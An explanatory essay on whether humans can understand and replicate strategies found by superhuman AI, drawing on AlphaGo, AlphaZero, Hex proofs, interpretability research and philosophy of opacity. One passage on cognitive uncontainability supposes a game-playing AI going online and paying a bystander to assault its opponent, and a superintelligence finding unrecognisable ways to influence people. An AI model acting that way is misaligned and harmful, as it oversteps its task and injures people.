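# Can humans understand and replicate the strategies that superhuman AI finds?

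## The claim and the systems it is about

A superhuman strategy is one that does better than anything people had come up with before seeing it. Computers have had such strategies in chess since the 1990s and in the East Asian board game Go since 2016. The newer programs learned their strategies through training, and no programmer wrote them down as rules, which raises the question of whether people can work out what the programs do and learn to do it too. One answer is an unqualified yes. On this view, even a superintelligence, a system that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task, could find no strategy that people couldn't understand if they had long enough to listen.

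### Three versions of the claim

The claim is that for every strategy a superintelligent system finds, there is an explanation that a human could grasp given enough time. A strategy is a way of choosing actions across all the situations that may arise, so explaining why one move won one game is not enough. A single strategy with no explanation a human could grasp would refute the claim. The claim can be true even if nobody ever finds the explanations and the system never offers them. The time needed may differ for each strategy and has no upper limit, so it may exceed a human life.

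The claim is therefore about what is possible in principle, ignoring lifespan. It leaves open whether to ignore memory limits too, which makes a big difference. In the published conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggests that the human brain could in theory learn anything computable, but immediately adds that any finite system has limited time and memory.

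A weaker claim holds that humans could grasp explanations of most useful strategies. A few counterexamples would not refute it, and it may be all that an engineer or a doctor needs. It is also vaguer, since somebody has to decide which strategies are useful and how to count them. A stronger claim adds that a human who has grasped the explanation could then replicate the strategy, which means performing as well as the machine in new situations without its help. Understanding a strategy does not guarantee being able to replicate it. For example, anyone can learn every step a pocket calculator uses to do long division and still be unable to match its speed.

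### What a policy is

In technical work, a strategy takes the form of a policy, which is a function from situations to actions. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that a whole policy can be written out. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and most of those never come up in a real game. A policy can be a table that lists each arrangement and the square the player should mark next. It can also be a few rules. The player completes a row if possible, otherwise blocks the opponent's row, otherwise creates two threats at once or stops the opponent from doing so, otherwise takes the centre, and otherwise takes a corner.

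The table and the rules can recommend the same moves, but a child can learn the rules in an afternoon and say what each is for, while the table only lists moves. Noughts and crosses has nothing superhuman to explain, however. The research group AI Impacts, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, uses it as the example of a task so easy that people already do it almost perfectly.

Chess and Go have too many positions for a computer to list the value of each one in a table. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimate the number of possible lines of play as *b* to the power *d*, where *b* is the number of legal moves in a typical position and *d* is the length of a game. For chess, *b* is about 35 and *d* about 80, which gives more than 10¹²³ lines. For Go, *b* is about 250 and *d* about 150, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰.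 In theory, one could work back from the finished games to find every position's true value, which is the result under perfect play by both sides, but no computer can visit all the positions.

Programs therefore look ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies, which is called tree search. To prune the tree, they can stop a line early and use a value estimate, a number for how good the position looks, instead of searching the rest of the game. They can also consider only the moves that a policy rates as promising.

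In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces the pairing of search with an evaluation function back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue still worked that way when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People designed the evaluation functions in these programs. The 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading chess program, scored a position by adding up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. A chess player can read these features and weights and disagree with them.

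A neural network has no such list. It consists of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers, with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to bring the output closer to some target. Nobody chooses the individual weights or can look up what any one of them stands for.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to play Go, combined these pieces. Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games on an internet Go server, until it could predict the expert's next move 57 percent of the time. They then improved it through self-play, in which the network played earlier versions of itself and training made the moves from won games more probable and the moves from lost games less probable. The improved network won more than 80 percent of its games against the one trained only to imitate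 humans. Finally, they trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. It memorised the results when trained on complete human games, so they generated 30 million new positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

During a game, AlphaGo combined its policy and value networks through Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by sampling lines of play and leaves many moves untried. Each simulation started at the current position and followed one path down the tree. At every step it took the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gave the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The bonus steered the search towards moves that had a high probability under the policy network, and it shrank as visits accumulated. At the end of the path, the value network rated the position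 and a fast, crude policy played the game to a finish. The program then combined the two results and used them to update the average for every move on the path. When time ran out, it played the move it had visited most.

This version beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. People remember that match mainly for one strange move, Move 37. Plaat reports that human players now study AlphaGo's games for ideas.

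AlphaZero, its successor, needed no human games at all. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, the program began with random play and the rules. A single network takes a position and returns both a set of move probabilities **p** and a value estimate *v*. Tree search, guided by that network, chooses the moves for both sides, and after each game training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the quantity

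*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

where *z* is the actual result (+1, 0 or −1) and **π** records how the search divided its attention among the moves. The squared term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The middle term pulls the network's first guess towards the moves that the search came to prefer, and the last one keeps the weights small. Search improves on the guess, training moves the guess towards the improvement, and the next search starts from a better place.

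After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish. In a match of 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80 thousand positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues found that during training it had independently discovered the twelve openings that people play most often.

The strategy of such a system lies in both its weights and its search, so an explanation has to cover both. A test of AlphaGo's policy network shows how much of the strategy is in the weights. With search switched off, the network still won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

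AlphaGo and AlphaZero are superhuman only at board games, so the claim is not about them. They are still relevant to it, because a superintelligent system could find any strategy that AlphaZero found. A single chess strategy with no explanation that people could grasp would therefore disprove the universal claim. If people came to understand a hundred chess strategies, that would support the weaker claim but leave the universal one open.

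### Where a machine's advantage comes from

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, knowledge that humans do not yet have, and new ways of reasoning over knowledge that humans already have. The reason a strategy is hard to explain depends on which of these it comes from.

Deep Blue is a clear example of a system that relied on computing power. Demis Hassabis, reviewing Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* in 2017, described it as a set of rules distilled from grandmasters plus a brute-force search, and said it could not have played noughts and crosses without complete reprogramming. It is easy to explain how such a program works, but it may be harder to explain why it prefers one move to another if the only answer is that the move came out best over millions of lines. A person could in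 principle follow the calculation and might still not learn why the move is better. At one position per second, without sleep, following a single second of Stockfish's search would take a little over two years, and a second of AlphaZero's about 22 hours.

If the machine relies on new knowledge that humans have no word for, someone must first find the idea and then teach it using things the learner already knows. Schut and colleagues allow that this may take new language. But the claim seems most plausible for this kind of knowledge, because the idea may be short once it has been isolated, and extra time is what a student needs to learn it.

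When a strategy combines familiar ideas in a new way, people already have the words for it, but habit makes it harder to understand. In one position that Schut and colleagues discuss, most chess players would continue a kingside attack by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup its pieces on the queenside. Any club player is familiar with regrouping, but doing it at that moment is surprising. The researchers conjecture that people have fixed expectations about which ideas belong in which positions, and that AlphaZero, which never learned from human games, lacks them. An explanation in familiar words may therefore fail unnoticed, because the listener recognizes a principle they already hold and misses the change in when to apply it.

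These sources overlap. Hassabis describes neural networks as the product of massive computation done in advance, which compresses knowledge into a form the program can use quickly. The apparent insight in AlphaZero's weights is also the product of a very large number of games. It may consist of ideas a person could learn or of countless small adjustments with no idea behind them, and one has to find out which case by case.

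### Two opposed statements

A plain version of the case for unlimited explanation appears on the discussion forum LessWrong, in the comments on *AI risk*, a post that was online by May 2014. A commenter called Shmi had compared humans facing an advanced AI to chimpanzees facing humans, arguing that a chimpanzee could not understand our ethics however patiently we explained them. An account displayed only as "anonymous" replied that chimpanzees lack language, whereas the AI and humans both have it. If both sides had an arbitrarily large amount of time and resources to talk, the commenter asked, "do you really think we'd never come to a common understanding?"

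That exchange was about an AI's goals, and applying the argument to strategies takes a further step that needs its own support. A chess program's goal can be stated in one word, but describing how the program reaches it may take many books. The argument also depends heavily on shared language. Shmi answered that an AI might need to make its listener smarter before it could explain anything, which would mean that humans as they are could not understand the explanation. Another participant, writing as pragmatist, pointed out that the comparison between species can also support the opposite conclusion, since humans convey more to chimpanzees than a fish could to an amoeba. A far more intelligent speaker might therefore also be far better at explaining. The physicist David Deutsch has defended a much more general case for the reach of human understanding.

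In *davidmanheim's shortform*, a series of brief posts on the same forum, David Manheim argues that the answer depends on the domain. Chess is bounded because it remains the same game however strong the player is, and a person can watch AlphaZero's games and mostly see what is going on. Other domains may have no such limit. Manheim imagines a superintelligence composing brilliantly structured music that sounds like static to humans, though he is unsure whether the idea of music so far beyond us is coherent. Some work would remain understandable because it has to serve people. For example, a city would be badly designed if its residents could not find their way around it.

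The contrast is useful, though bounded may not mean understandable. The writer Gwern objected in the same thread that computers have already produced perfect play that no human can make sense of for some chess endings. Manheim replied that those results come from exhaustive search, not greater intelligence. He may be right about their source, but the universal claim covers every strategy a superintelligent system finds, by whatever means, so his reply does not defend it.

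Whether the claim holds depends on what it takes to understand a strategy, which human limits "given enough time" removes, and whether something that can be explained could still be too large or too strange for a human mind. It also depends on evidence about what people have learned from the play, proofs and algorithms of machines that surpassed them, how well researchers can turn a trained network into something people can read, and when it is wise to act on the reasons a machine gives.

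## Following, checking, understanding and replicating a strategy

Someone who says they understand a machine's strategy may mean any of four things. Following a strategy means carrying out or tracing each of its steps, with or without seeing their purpose. Checking it means establishing that it works. Understanding it means knowing why it works, well enough to say what would change if the situation changed. Replicating it means matching its performance in new situations, after study and without the machine's help. The universal claim is about understanding, and the stronger claim adds replicating. People can often follow or check a strategy while still being far from understanding or replicating it.

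### Following

A tablebase is a computed table that gives the result and the best move for every position of a chess endgame. A beginner who looks up each move plays perfectly, but doesn't understand why the moves are good and can't play that well without the table.

Simulatability is the nearest technical term for people being able to follow a strategy. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggests that a person fully understands a model only if they can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. People can disagree about how long is reasonable, but Lipton thinks human limits keep that disagreement within several orders of magnitude.

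Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the length of one calculation. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If every path is 20 questions long, the tree has 2²⁰ endpoints, or about a million. A person can follow one path in a few minutes but can't take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore argues that decision trees and lists of rules aren't inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a small neural network. Simulatable trees have to be small, so *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits their depth.

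Simulatability has no standard test. In the survey behind *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), people answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and the score was the share of correct answers. A high score shows that people can work out the output, but they may still not know why the formula predicts anything well.

### Checking

People can check a strategy by its results. AlphaZero's unbeaten match against Stockfish showed that it was the stronger player, even to spectators who couldn't understand its moves. But results cover only the opponents and positions that came up. A proof can cover every possible reply, though it may not teach anyone how to play either.

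The board game Hex is the standard example. Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. The mathematician John Nash proved that the first player can always win. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) gives the argument in a few lines. Hex is finite and cannot end in a draw, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it is the second player. The first player can then place a stone anywhere, pretend to be the second player, and use that strategy. If the strategy calls for the cell where the extra stone is, the first player places another stone anywhere. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player wins as well. The players can't both win, so the first player must be the one with the winning strategy.

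Someone who follows this argument understands why the first player can win but still doesn't know where to put the first stone. They have established that a winning strategy exists, but they haven't checked any particular strategy.

*Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza, 2026) reports that explicit winning strategies are known only for relatively small Hex boards. On the 3×3 board, the first player takes the centre, which leaves a pair of empty cells between the centre and each of that player's sides. Whenever the opponent takes one cell of a pair, the first player takes the other. A child could follow, check, understand and replicate that strategy within minutes. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) calls the game on the usual 11×11 board "ultra-weakly solved", meaning that mathematicians have proved who wins but not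 how. They do have an explicit strategy for a first player who is allowed to begin with two stones, and *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (2025) adds another. Its proof relies on a computer program to solve some positions, so a reader can be confident that the opening wins without tracing every line.

Bodwin and Grossman show that it is hard in general to get from a proof that the first player can win to the winning move itself. For the wider class of games that includes Hex, they prove that finding the best first move is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They start from half-played Hex positions, where deciding the winner is already known to be PSPACE-hard, and build a new game around two copies of such a position. Each player wants one of two tokens. The holder of the red token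 must win as Red on at least one copy, the holder of the blue token must win as Blue on both, and anyone who gets both tokens wins at once. Strategy-stealing guarantees that the first player can win the new game. But taking the blue token is a winning first move exactly when Blue wins the original position, so finding the winning first move also solves the hard problem. The result does not cover Hex from an empty board, where a talented player might be able to avoid the hard positions.

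Nobody knows the strategy for large Hex boards, but in a zero-knowledge proof one person knows the answer and convinces another without revealing any of it. Suppose a planner knows a round trip that visits every town on a large map exactly once, and a client doubts it. In a scheme devised by the computer scientist Manuel Blum, the planner copies the map with the town names scrambled and writes each road on a separate card, face down. The client then chooses at random whether the planner must turn over all the cards and reveal how the names were scrambled, which shows that the copy matches the original map, or turn over only the cards that form the round trip.

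A planner who knows no round trip can prepare for only one of the two demands, so the client has at least a 50% chance of catching them in each round. After 20 rounds, each with a fresh copy, the planner's chance of escaping detection is at most 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. The client learns nothing about the route because they never see both answers for the same copy. They can't convince a third person with a recording, because the planner and client could have agreed on the demands beforehand.

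Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* showed that, if secure encryption exists, every problem in the class NP has proofs that reveal only that a claim is true. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A machine could therefore convince a haulage firm that a delivery plan exists below a certain cost, without teaching the firm anything about planning.

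### Understanding

Being told the correct reason is not enough for understanding either. In a common philosophical example, a father tells his young daughter that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. She can repeat the reason, but she has no idea how faulty wiring starts a fire. Most philosophers who discuss the case agree that she does not understand why the house burned down.

The philosopher Alison Hills describes what is missing as a set of abilities. In her account, someone who understands why *p* is true, where *q* is the reason, can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also conclude *p* from *q*, and reason the same way in a similar case where the facts differ slightly. Hills calls this having the relationship between *p* and *q* "under your control".

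Asking about a similar case is the most useful way to test whether someone understands a strategy. A chess student who hears that AlphaZero withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side of the board can repeat that explanation without understanding it. To show understanding, the student would have to judge whether the retreat is still right after one enemy pawn has moved, and explain why.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, graded people's written reasons for a move in noughts and crosses from 0 to 4. "This move gives me a pair" earns a 1 because it correctly names one relevant feature. An answer must name all the relevant features, unambiguously and in the right order, to earn a 3. Only a 4 requires the answer to explain cause and effect, for example that the move makes two pairs and blocks the opponent, who now can't win in one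 turn and can block only one of the pairs. A learner could earn a 3 by reciting a rule, so a 4 comes closest to what Hills means, though the scale measures only what people can put into words.

Strong players may know more than they can put into words. Ai and colleagues note that practice produces implicit knowledge, which people use automatically and cannot inspect or describe. Engineers have used machine learning to reconstruct the skills of pilots and crane operators from records of what they did, because people can use such skills easily but struggle to explain them. Similarly, a Go professional who has played through thousands of AlphaGo's games might pick up part of its style and play it well in new positions, yet only be able to say that a move feels right. Such a player has some of the abilities Hills describes, since they can reach the right conclusion when the facts change, but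 they cannot explain that conclusion.

### Michie's three grades and how to measure teaching

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning that take human understanding into account. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbolic form, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner teaches what it has learned to a human, who then performs better than they would have after studying the data alone. Strong and ultra-strong learning differ because a person may be able to read a rule but not use it.

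Plaat places AlphaGo, along with most of modern machine learning, in the weak grade. That grade describes only what the program does for its users, so people might still be able to learn the strategy by other means, such as studying the games. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the ultra-strong grade makes explanation an empirical question, and that different scientists may need different explanations. For example, an explanation that teaches a grandmaster may be useless to a beginner.

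Ai and colleagues turned Michie's idea into a number, the explanatory effect:

E_ex = (mean score of people taught by the machine's explanation) − (mean score of people who studied the same examples alone)

Both groups take the test on new cases. A positive value means the explanation helped, and a negative value means it did harm. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the two groups are separate random samples and that nobody may look at the study material during the test. If people could consult it, the test would measure following.

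Suppose 80 people try 20 positions from a game and find the best move in 45 percent of them. Researchers randomly divide them into two groups of 40 and show both groups the same dozen solved positions, but give only one group the machine's explanation. On 20 new positions, the taught group scores 75 percent and the self-study group 60 percent, so E_ex is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. Without the self-study group, the researchers would have attributed the whole rise from 45 to 75 percent to the explanation, although half of it came from seeing solved examples. If the explanation had instead been a long list of rules and the taught group had scored only 50 percent, those people would still have improved, but E_ex would be −0.10, meaning they would have learned more without the explanation.

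How convincing a gap is also depends on the size of the groups. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, two groups of 40 will typically differ by about 4.5 points by chance, so a gap of 15 is convincing. With groups of five, the typical chance gap is about 13 points, so a gap of 15 would mean little. Ai, Langer and colleagues therefore treat a positive value as necessary for calling a machine ultra-strong, but as sufficient only with appropriate statistical tests.

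The learners also need room to improve. Many people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so in 2020 Ai and colleagues disguised it as the Island Game, a game with the same structure that players are less likely to recognise. A player wins by controlling three territories on one island or three with the same resource.

E_ex can be positive even when people remain far behind the machine, because the formula does not include the machine's own score. In the invented example, the machine might find the best move every time, which would put it 25 points ahead of the people it taught. An E_ex of 0.15 could also come from scores of 20 and 5 percent. A value of zero does not show that a strategy is beyond human understanding, because the definition allows only a brief period of study, while the universal claim allows as much time as anyone needs.

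### What exactly people replicate

Copying a single action is easy. Any Go player can now play AlphaGo's Move 37 if the same position comes up. Explaining a single action is harder, and Ai and colleagues contrast it with explaining a diagnosis. A program that finds a tumour in an image can highlight the tissue that led to its answer, but an explanation of a move has to include how the move affects later positions, and therefore part of the strategy.

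A person can replicate the whole policy without making the same moves as the machine. On many of the Hex boards that researchers have solved, at least half of the opening moves win, so good players would lose marks on a test that accepted only the machine's choice.

Whether humans can replicate a strategy also depends on whether speed counts as part of the performance. If it does, the stronger claim is already false, because no one can calculate as fast as a pocket calculator. If it doesn't, a patient person with a pencil can replicate the calculator perfectly. Anyone testing the stronger claim therefore has to say how much time the human gets per move, since a week is fine in correspondence chess but too long for a pilot.

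People can replicate a strategy without being able to discover it themselves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes an experiment in which people could not reliably work out a relation from examples but could apply a machine's definition of it to new cases. Explanations can sometimes help with discovery too. Ai, Langer and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which machine explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, an efficient way to sort a list. However, people who can learn a machine's strategies but cannot find such strategies themselves will still need the machine to find new ones.

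## What "in principle" and "in practice" assume

The universal claim is about what people could do in principle, meaning without certain limits. The phrase has no definite meaning until someone says which limits. Saying that people could do something without a chess clock is very different from saying they could do it if they never died, but both may be described as "in principle".

### A scale of limits

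The table starts with an expert who gets no special help and removes more limits in each row.

| Who has to understand | Limits removed | What the claim then asserts |
|---|---|---|
| One expert under a game clock | None | An expert could grasp any strategy within minutes |
| An expert with a year of study | The clock | Any strategy fits into a one-year course |
| An expert with paper and computers | Limits on storing and calculating | An expert could grasp any strategy with tools for handling the details |
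| A research community over generations | One person's lifespan and workload | People could grasp any strategy between them |
| An unaging human with unlimited memory | Ageing and forgetting | A single human could grasp any strategy if they never died or forgot anything |
| A human with an altered brain | The limits of the human brain | Some mind that began as a human one could grasp any strategy |

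The claim becomes easier to defend further down the table. If people have only minutes or a year to learn, the claim is false even for strategies that humans already use. For example, a superintelligence could find the techniques surgeons use today, but nobody learns surgery in a year.

Whether an expert with a computer understands a strategy depends on what they use the computer for. If they ask it for the best move, they are only following it, but if they use it to store notes and test their guesses, it can help them learn. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. The proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. As Beisbart recounts in *Opacity thought through* (2021), Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof was not surveyable,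 because mathematicians could not check it by hand. Paul Teller replied that the mathematicians who produced it had surveyed every configuration, with a computer's help.

A research community can outlive its members and divide up the work, but may end up with nobody who understands the whole strategy. It also needs the strategy to stay the same long enough to study. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, so a new version can replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it.

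Unlimited memory can mean unlimited storage or unlimited working memory. With unlimited storage, such as an endless notebook, a person could look up anything they had ever learned but could still think about only a few things at once. Unlimited working memory would let them hold a million details in mind together and see how they fit. No human brain can do that, so assuming unlimited working memory means assuming an altered brain.

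If any change to the brain is allowed, the claim is trivially true, because one could rebuild the listener's brain until it worked like the machine. The LessWrong commenter Shmi suggested making the listener smarter first, which in effect accepts the claim only for altered humans. But the line between using a tool and having an altered mind isn't sharp. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, calls language perhaps humanity's most important "cognitive prosthesis", yet learning to speak doesn't make anyone less human. It is reasonable to distinguish learning, which uses abilities that human brains already have, from adding abilities that no human brain has.

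### Humphreys on opacity

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) gives two definitions that help to separate "in practice" from "in principle". A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These elements are, roughly, the steps a person would have to know to justify the result. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements.

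Ordinary opacity can disappear. A chess student who cannot see why a sacrifice works may see it after a lesson. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* explains that ordinary opacity depends on a person's state of knowledge, which can improve, while essential opacity depends on capacities that the paper assumes stay fixed. It also argues that both kinds come in degrees, since the same process can be more opaque to one person than to another.

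On these definitions, "in practice" covers everything people could achieve with the nature they have. That includes what a research community could do, or an expert with a year of study or a computer, because the people involved have ordinary human brains and lifespans. It excludes what a human with an altered brain could do, because that human has a different nature. The unaging human is the difficult case, because it depends on whether dying is part of human nature or only a circumstance. Humphreys treats computer simulations as essentially opaque, since no person can examine and justify every step. A defender of the universal claim, who ignores lifespan, can call the same simulation explainable. The two might disagree only about which human limits to take into account, and not about any fact of the simulation.

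Other writers use the terms more loosely. Wood and Rebera call a system opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it, and one of their reasons is that people may not yet know the mathematics or natural laws involved. Somebody could discover those laws later, so Humphreys would call this ordinary opacity at a particular time. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) notes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time. This is only a time limit, and it leaves open what engineers could learn from a recording of those steps.

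Beisbart objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements are relevant. If one divides a simulation into a few large steps, scientists may know them all, in which case the simulation isn't opaque. Nobody can know every step if the steps are single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Durán and Formanek tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque when people cannot check by hand that it is correct. Beisbart finds this too narrow and proposes that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His definition fits the universal claim better because that claim is about understanding rather than checking.

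Humphreys also warns against careless use of "in principle". He calls it a "philosophical fantasy" to say that people could in principle work out any simulation without computers, and points out that a weather model that takes a million years to run is useless for forecasting. But he accepts arguments about what is possible in principle when they are meant to show that some knowledge is impossible. Such arguments can work because no actual person could understand a strategy that an unaging human with unlimited memory could not. Showing that the unaging human could understand a strategy, however, would not show that actual people can.

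### Evaluating a chess move by hand

In 1952 Alan Turing played a game of chess using a program he had helped design. The program was too complex for the computers of the time, so he worked out its moves by hand. Nobody could work out a modern neural network's moves that way.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning after any legal chess move, so that it could make such estimates itself. The largest version has about 270 million parameters, or weights, and reads 79 tokens for each estimate. Each token is a single symbol, such as the piece on one square, and 77 of them describe the position.

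The network uses almost every parameter in one multiplication per token, so a single estimate takes about

270,000,000 × 79 ≈ 21 billion multiplications.

At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 213 billion seconds, or roughly 6,800 years without sleep, to evaluate one move. This is optimistic because the numbers have several digits and the total leaves out the additions. A typical position has about 30 legal moves and the network evaluates each of them, so choosing a move would take around 200,000 years. The network needs about 57 milliseconds on one of Google's AI chips.

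In practice, therefore, no single person could follow even one of the network's evaluations. A large enough group could, because many of the multiplications don't depend on each other and people could do them at the same time. About 20,000 people working eight hours every day would need roughly a year for one evaluation.

None of those people would learn why the move was good. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony similarly divided the work of producing giant mathematical tables among human computers. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* explains that each of them needed to understand only their own step, while a leading mathematician could survey the whole process. Nobody has that overview of the chess network, because its parameters came from training.

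Logicians call a procedure that people can carry out in this way an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines it as a finite set of exact instructions that produces the desired result in a finite number of steps. A human must be able to follow the instructions "in practice or in principle" with only paper and pencil, and without needing any insight. One example is the truth table, which tests whether a logical formula is true in every possible case. A formula with three basic statements has 2³ = 8 cases, which take a minute or two to check, but one with 40 has about a trillion, too many for a person to check in practice.

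An unaging human with enough paper could carry out the calculations of any computer program, including a superintelligent one. Doing so would not be evidence of understanding, because a program is an effective method, which by definition requires no insight to carry out. If following a strategy counted as understanding it, the claim that humans can understand every such program's strategy would be trivially true.

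The sum also doesn't show that the network is beyond human understanding, because people may not need to know every multiplication. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, in which the reader would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature. People understand water through concepts like these, without following individual molecules. They explain their own decisions in a similar way. Lipton notes that such explanations can be useful even though they are unlikely to reveal how the brain works.

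Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found some familiar ideas in this chess network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they tested whether they could tell from its internal activity when a position involved a concept such as control of the centre. In the early layers they were right up to 85 percent of the time, but by layer 15 their accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 percent, which is not far from guessing. The later layers may rely on ideas that people do not have, or on nothing that a person would call an idea. Doing more of the arithmetic by hand would not show which of these is true. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys later described the opacity of deep networks as "representational", so the number of steps is only part of the difficulty.

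The network's strategy isn't superhuman either. The network reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people, but Ruoss and colleagues found it was weaker than Stockfish. Its size is therefore little evidence of how large a superhuman strategy has to be.

### Missing facts and missing capacity

People can also fail to understand a strategy because they lack a fact. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety, discusses agents whose strategies people cannot foresee. The classic cause is that the agent is smarter than they are. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play at least as well by making those moves. This unpredictability does not count against the universal claim, because people often understand a move that they could not have predicted.

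In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent uses facts that people don't know to find strategies that they would not recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. Arbital's example is a person living about a thousand years ago who wants to cool a house. That person would understand a plan to bring cool water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces. But if they received the blueprint for an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to cool anything, because they would not know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools down when it expands, or that electricity can drive the compressor.

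A patient teacher could explain all this to people from a thousand years ago, because they had the same kind of brain as people today and lacked facts that can be taught. The same lessons would not help a chimpanzee, which lacks the capacity to understand them. One can test whether a learner lacks facts or capacity by teaching the facts and seeing whether the learner then understands.

Time alone does not supply missing facts. Someone who studied the blueprint for centuries without doing experiments might never discover how gases behave. The universal claim allows an explanation to include new facts, but the learner also needs a way to tell whether those facts are true. With an air conditioner, they can switch it on and feel the cold air. If a strategy depended on unknown physics, they might need a laboratory, so "given enough time" would also have to include enough equipment.

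How often people will be missing facts depends on the domain. Chemists know the rules of their subject well enough to be confident that no intelligence could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Human psychology is much less well understood, and a machine could find ways of influencing people that nobody would recognise in advance. In chess and Go, the rules are the only laws, and both sides know them. Unknown laws of nature therefore cannot be why people struggle to understand a chess program, and these games provide little evidence about strategies that rely on such laws. According to Arbital, this holds only while the machine stays within the game. A program that could not beat a competent player at noughts and crosses might still win by getting onto the internet and paying a bystander to punch the player.

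The discussion of strong uncontainability raises the open question of whether a superintelligence could have a strategy that remained unexplainable to people even after they had seen it work, as an air conditioner is to a chimpanzee. An unaging human with enough paper could simulate a mind that understood the strategy by carrying out that mind's calculations step by step, but this would not count as understanding, because the human would only be following the calculations. If people could deal with a strategy only in this way, the universal claim would be false. Some philosophers argue that no such strategy can exist because human understanding has no limits of this kind, though an explanation might still be too long for anyone to take in. The air conditioner example cannot settle the matter, because the people who lacked the idea were as human as the people who had it.

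## Is anything explainable beyond human understanding?

The physicist David Deutsch makes the best-known argument that human understanding has no outer limit. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, a superintelligence could be faster and better informed than people, but humans could understand any strategy that some other mind could. Several philosophers hold the opposite view, that human minds, like those of other animals, can grasp only some ideas. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people will be unable to understand some decisions of advanced AI.

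### Deutsch's argument

The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that this depends on what our brains supposedly lack. If they lack speed or memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper. If they lack something that no machine could supply, then Rees is in effect saying that part of the world has no explanation. Deutsch sees no more reason to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain than in the gods of Greek myth.

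He gives a fuller version in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel. The book and the interview together give this argument:

1. Human minds compute. The brain is a physical machine that processes information.
2. A human with pencil, paper and enough time can carry out any computation.
3. Other minds can therefore differ from human minds only in speed, memory and knowledge.
4. People can extend all three.
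5. So whatever can be explained can be explained to people.

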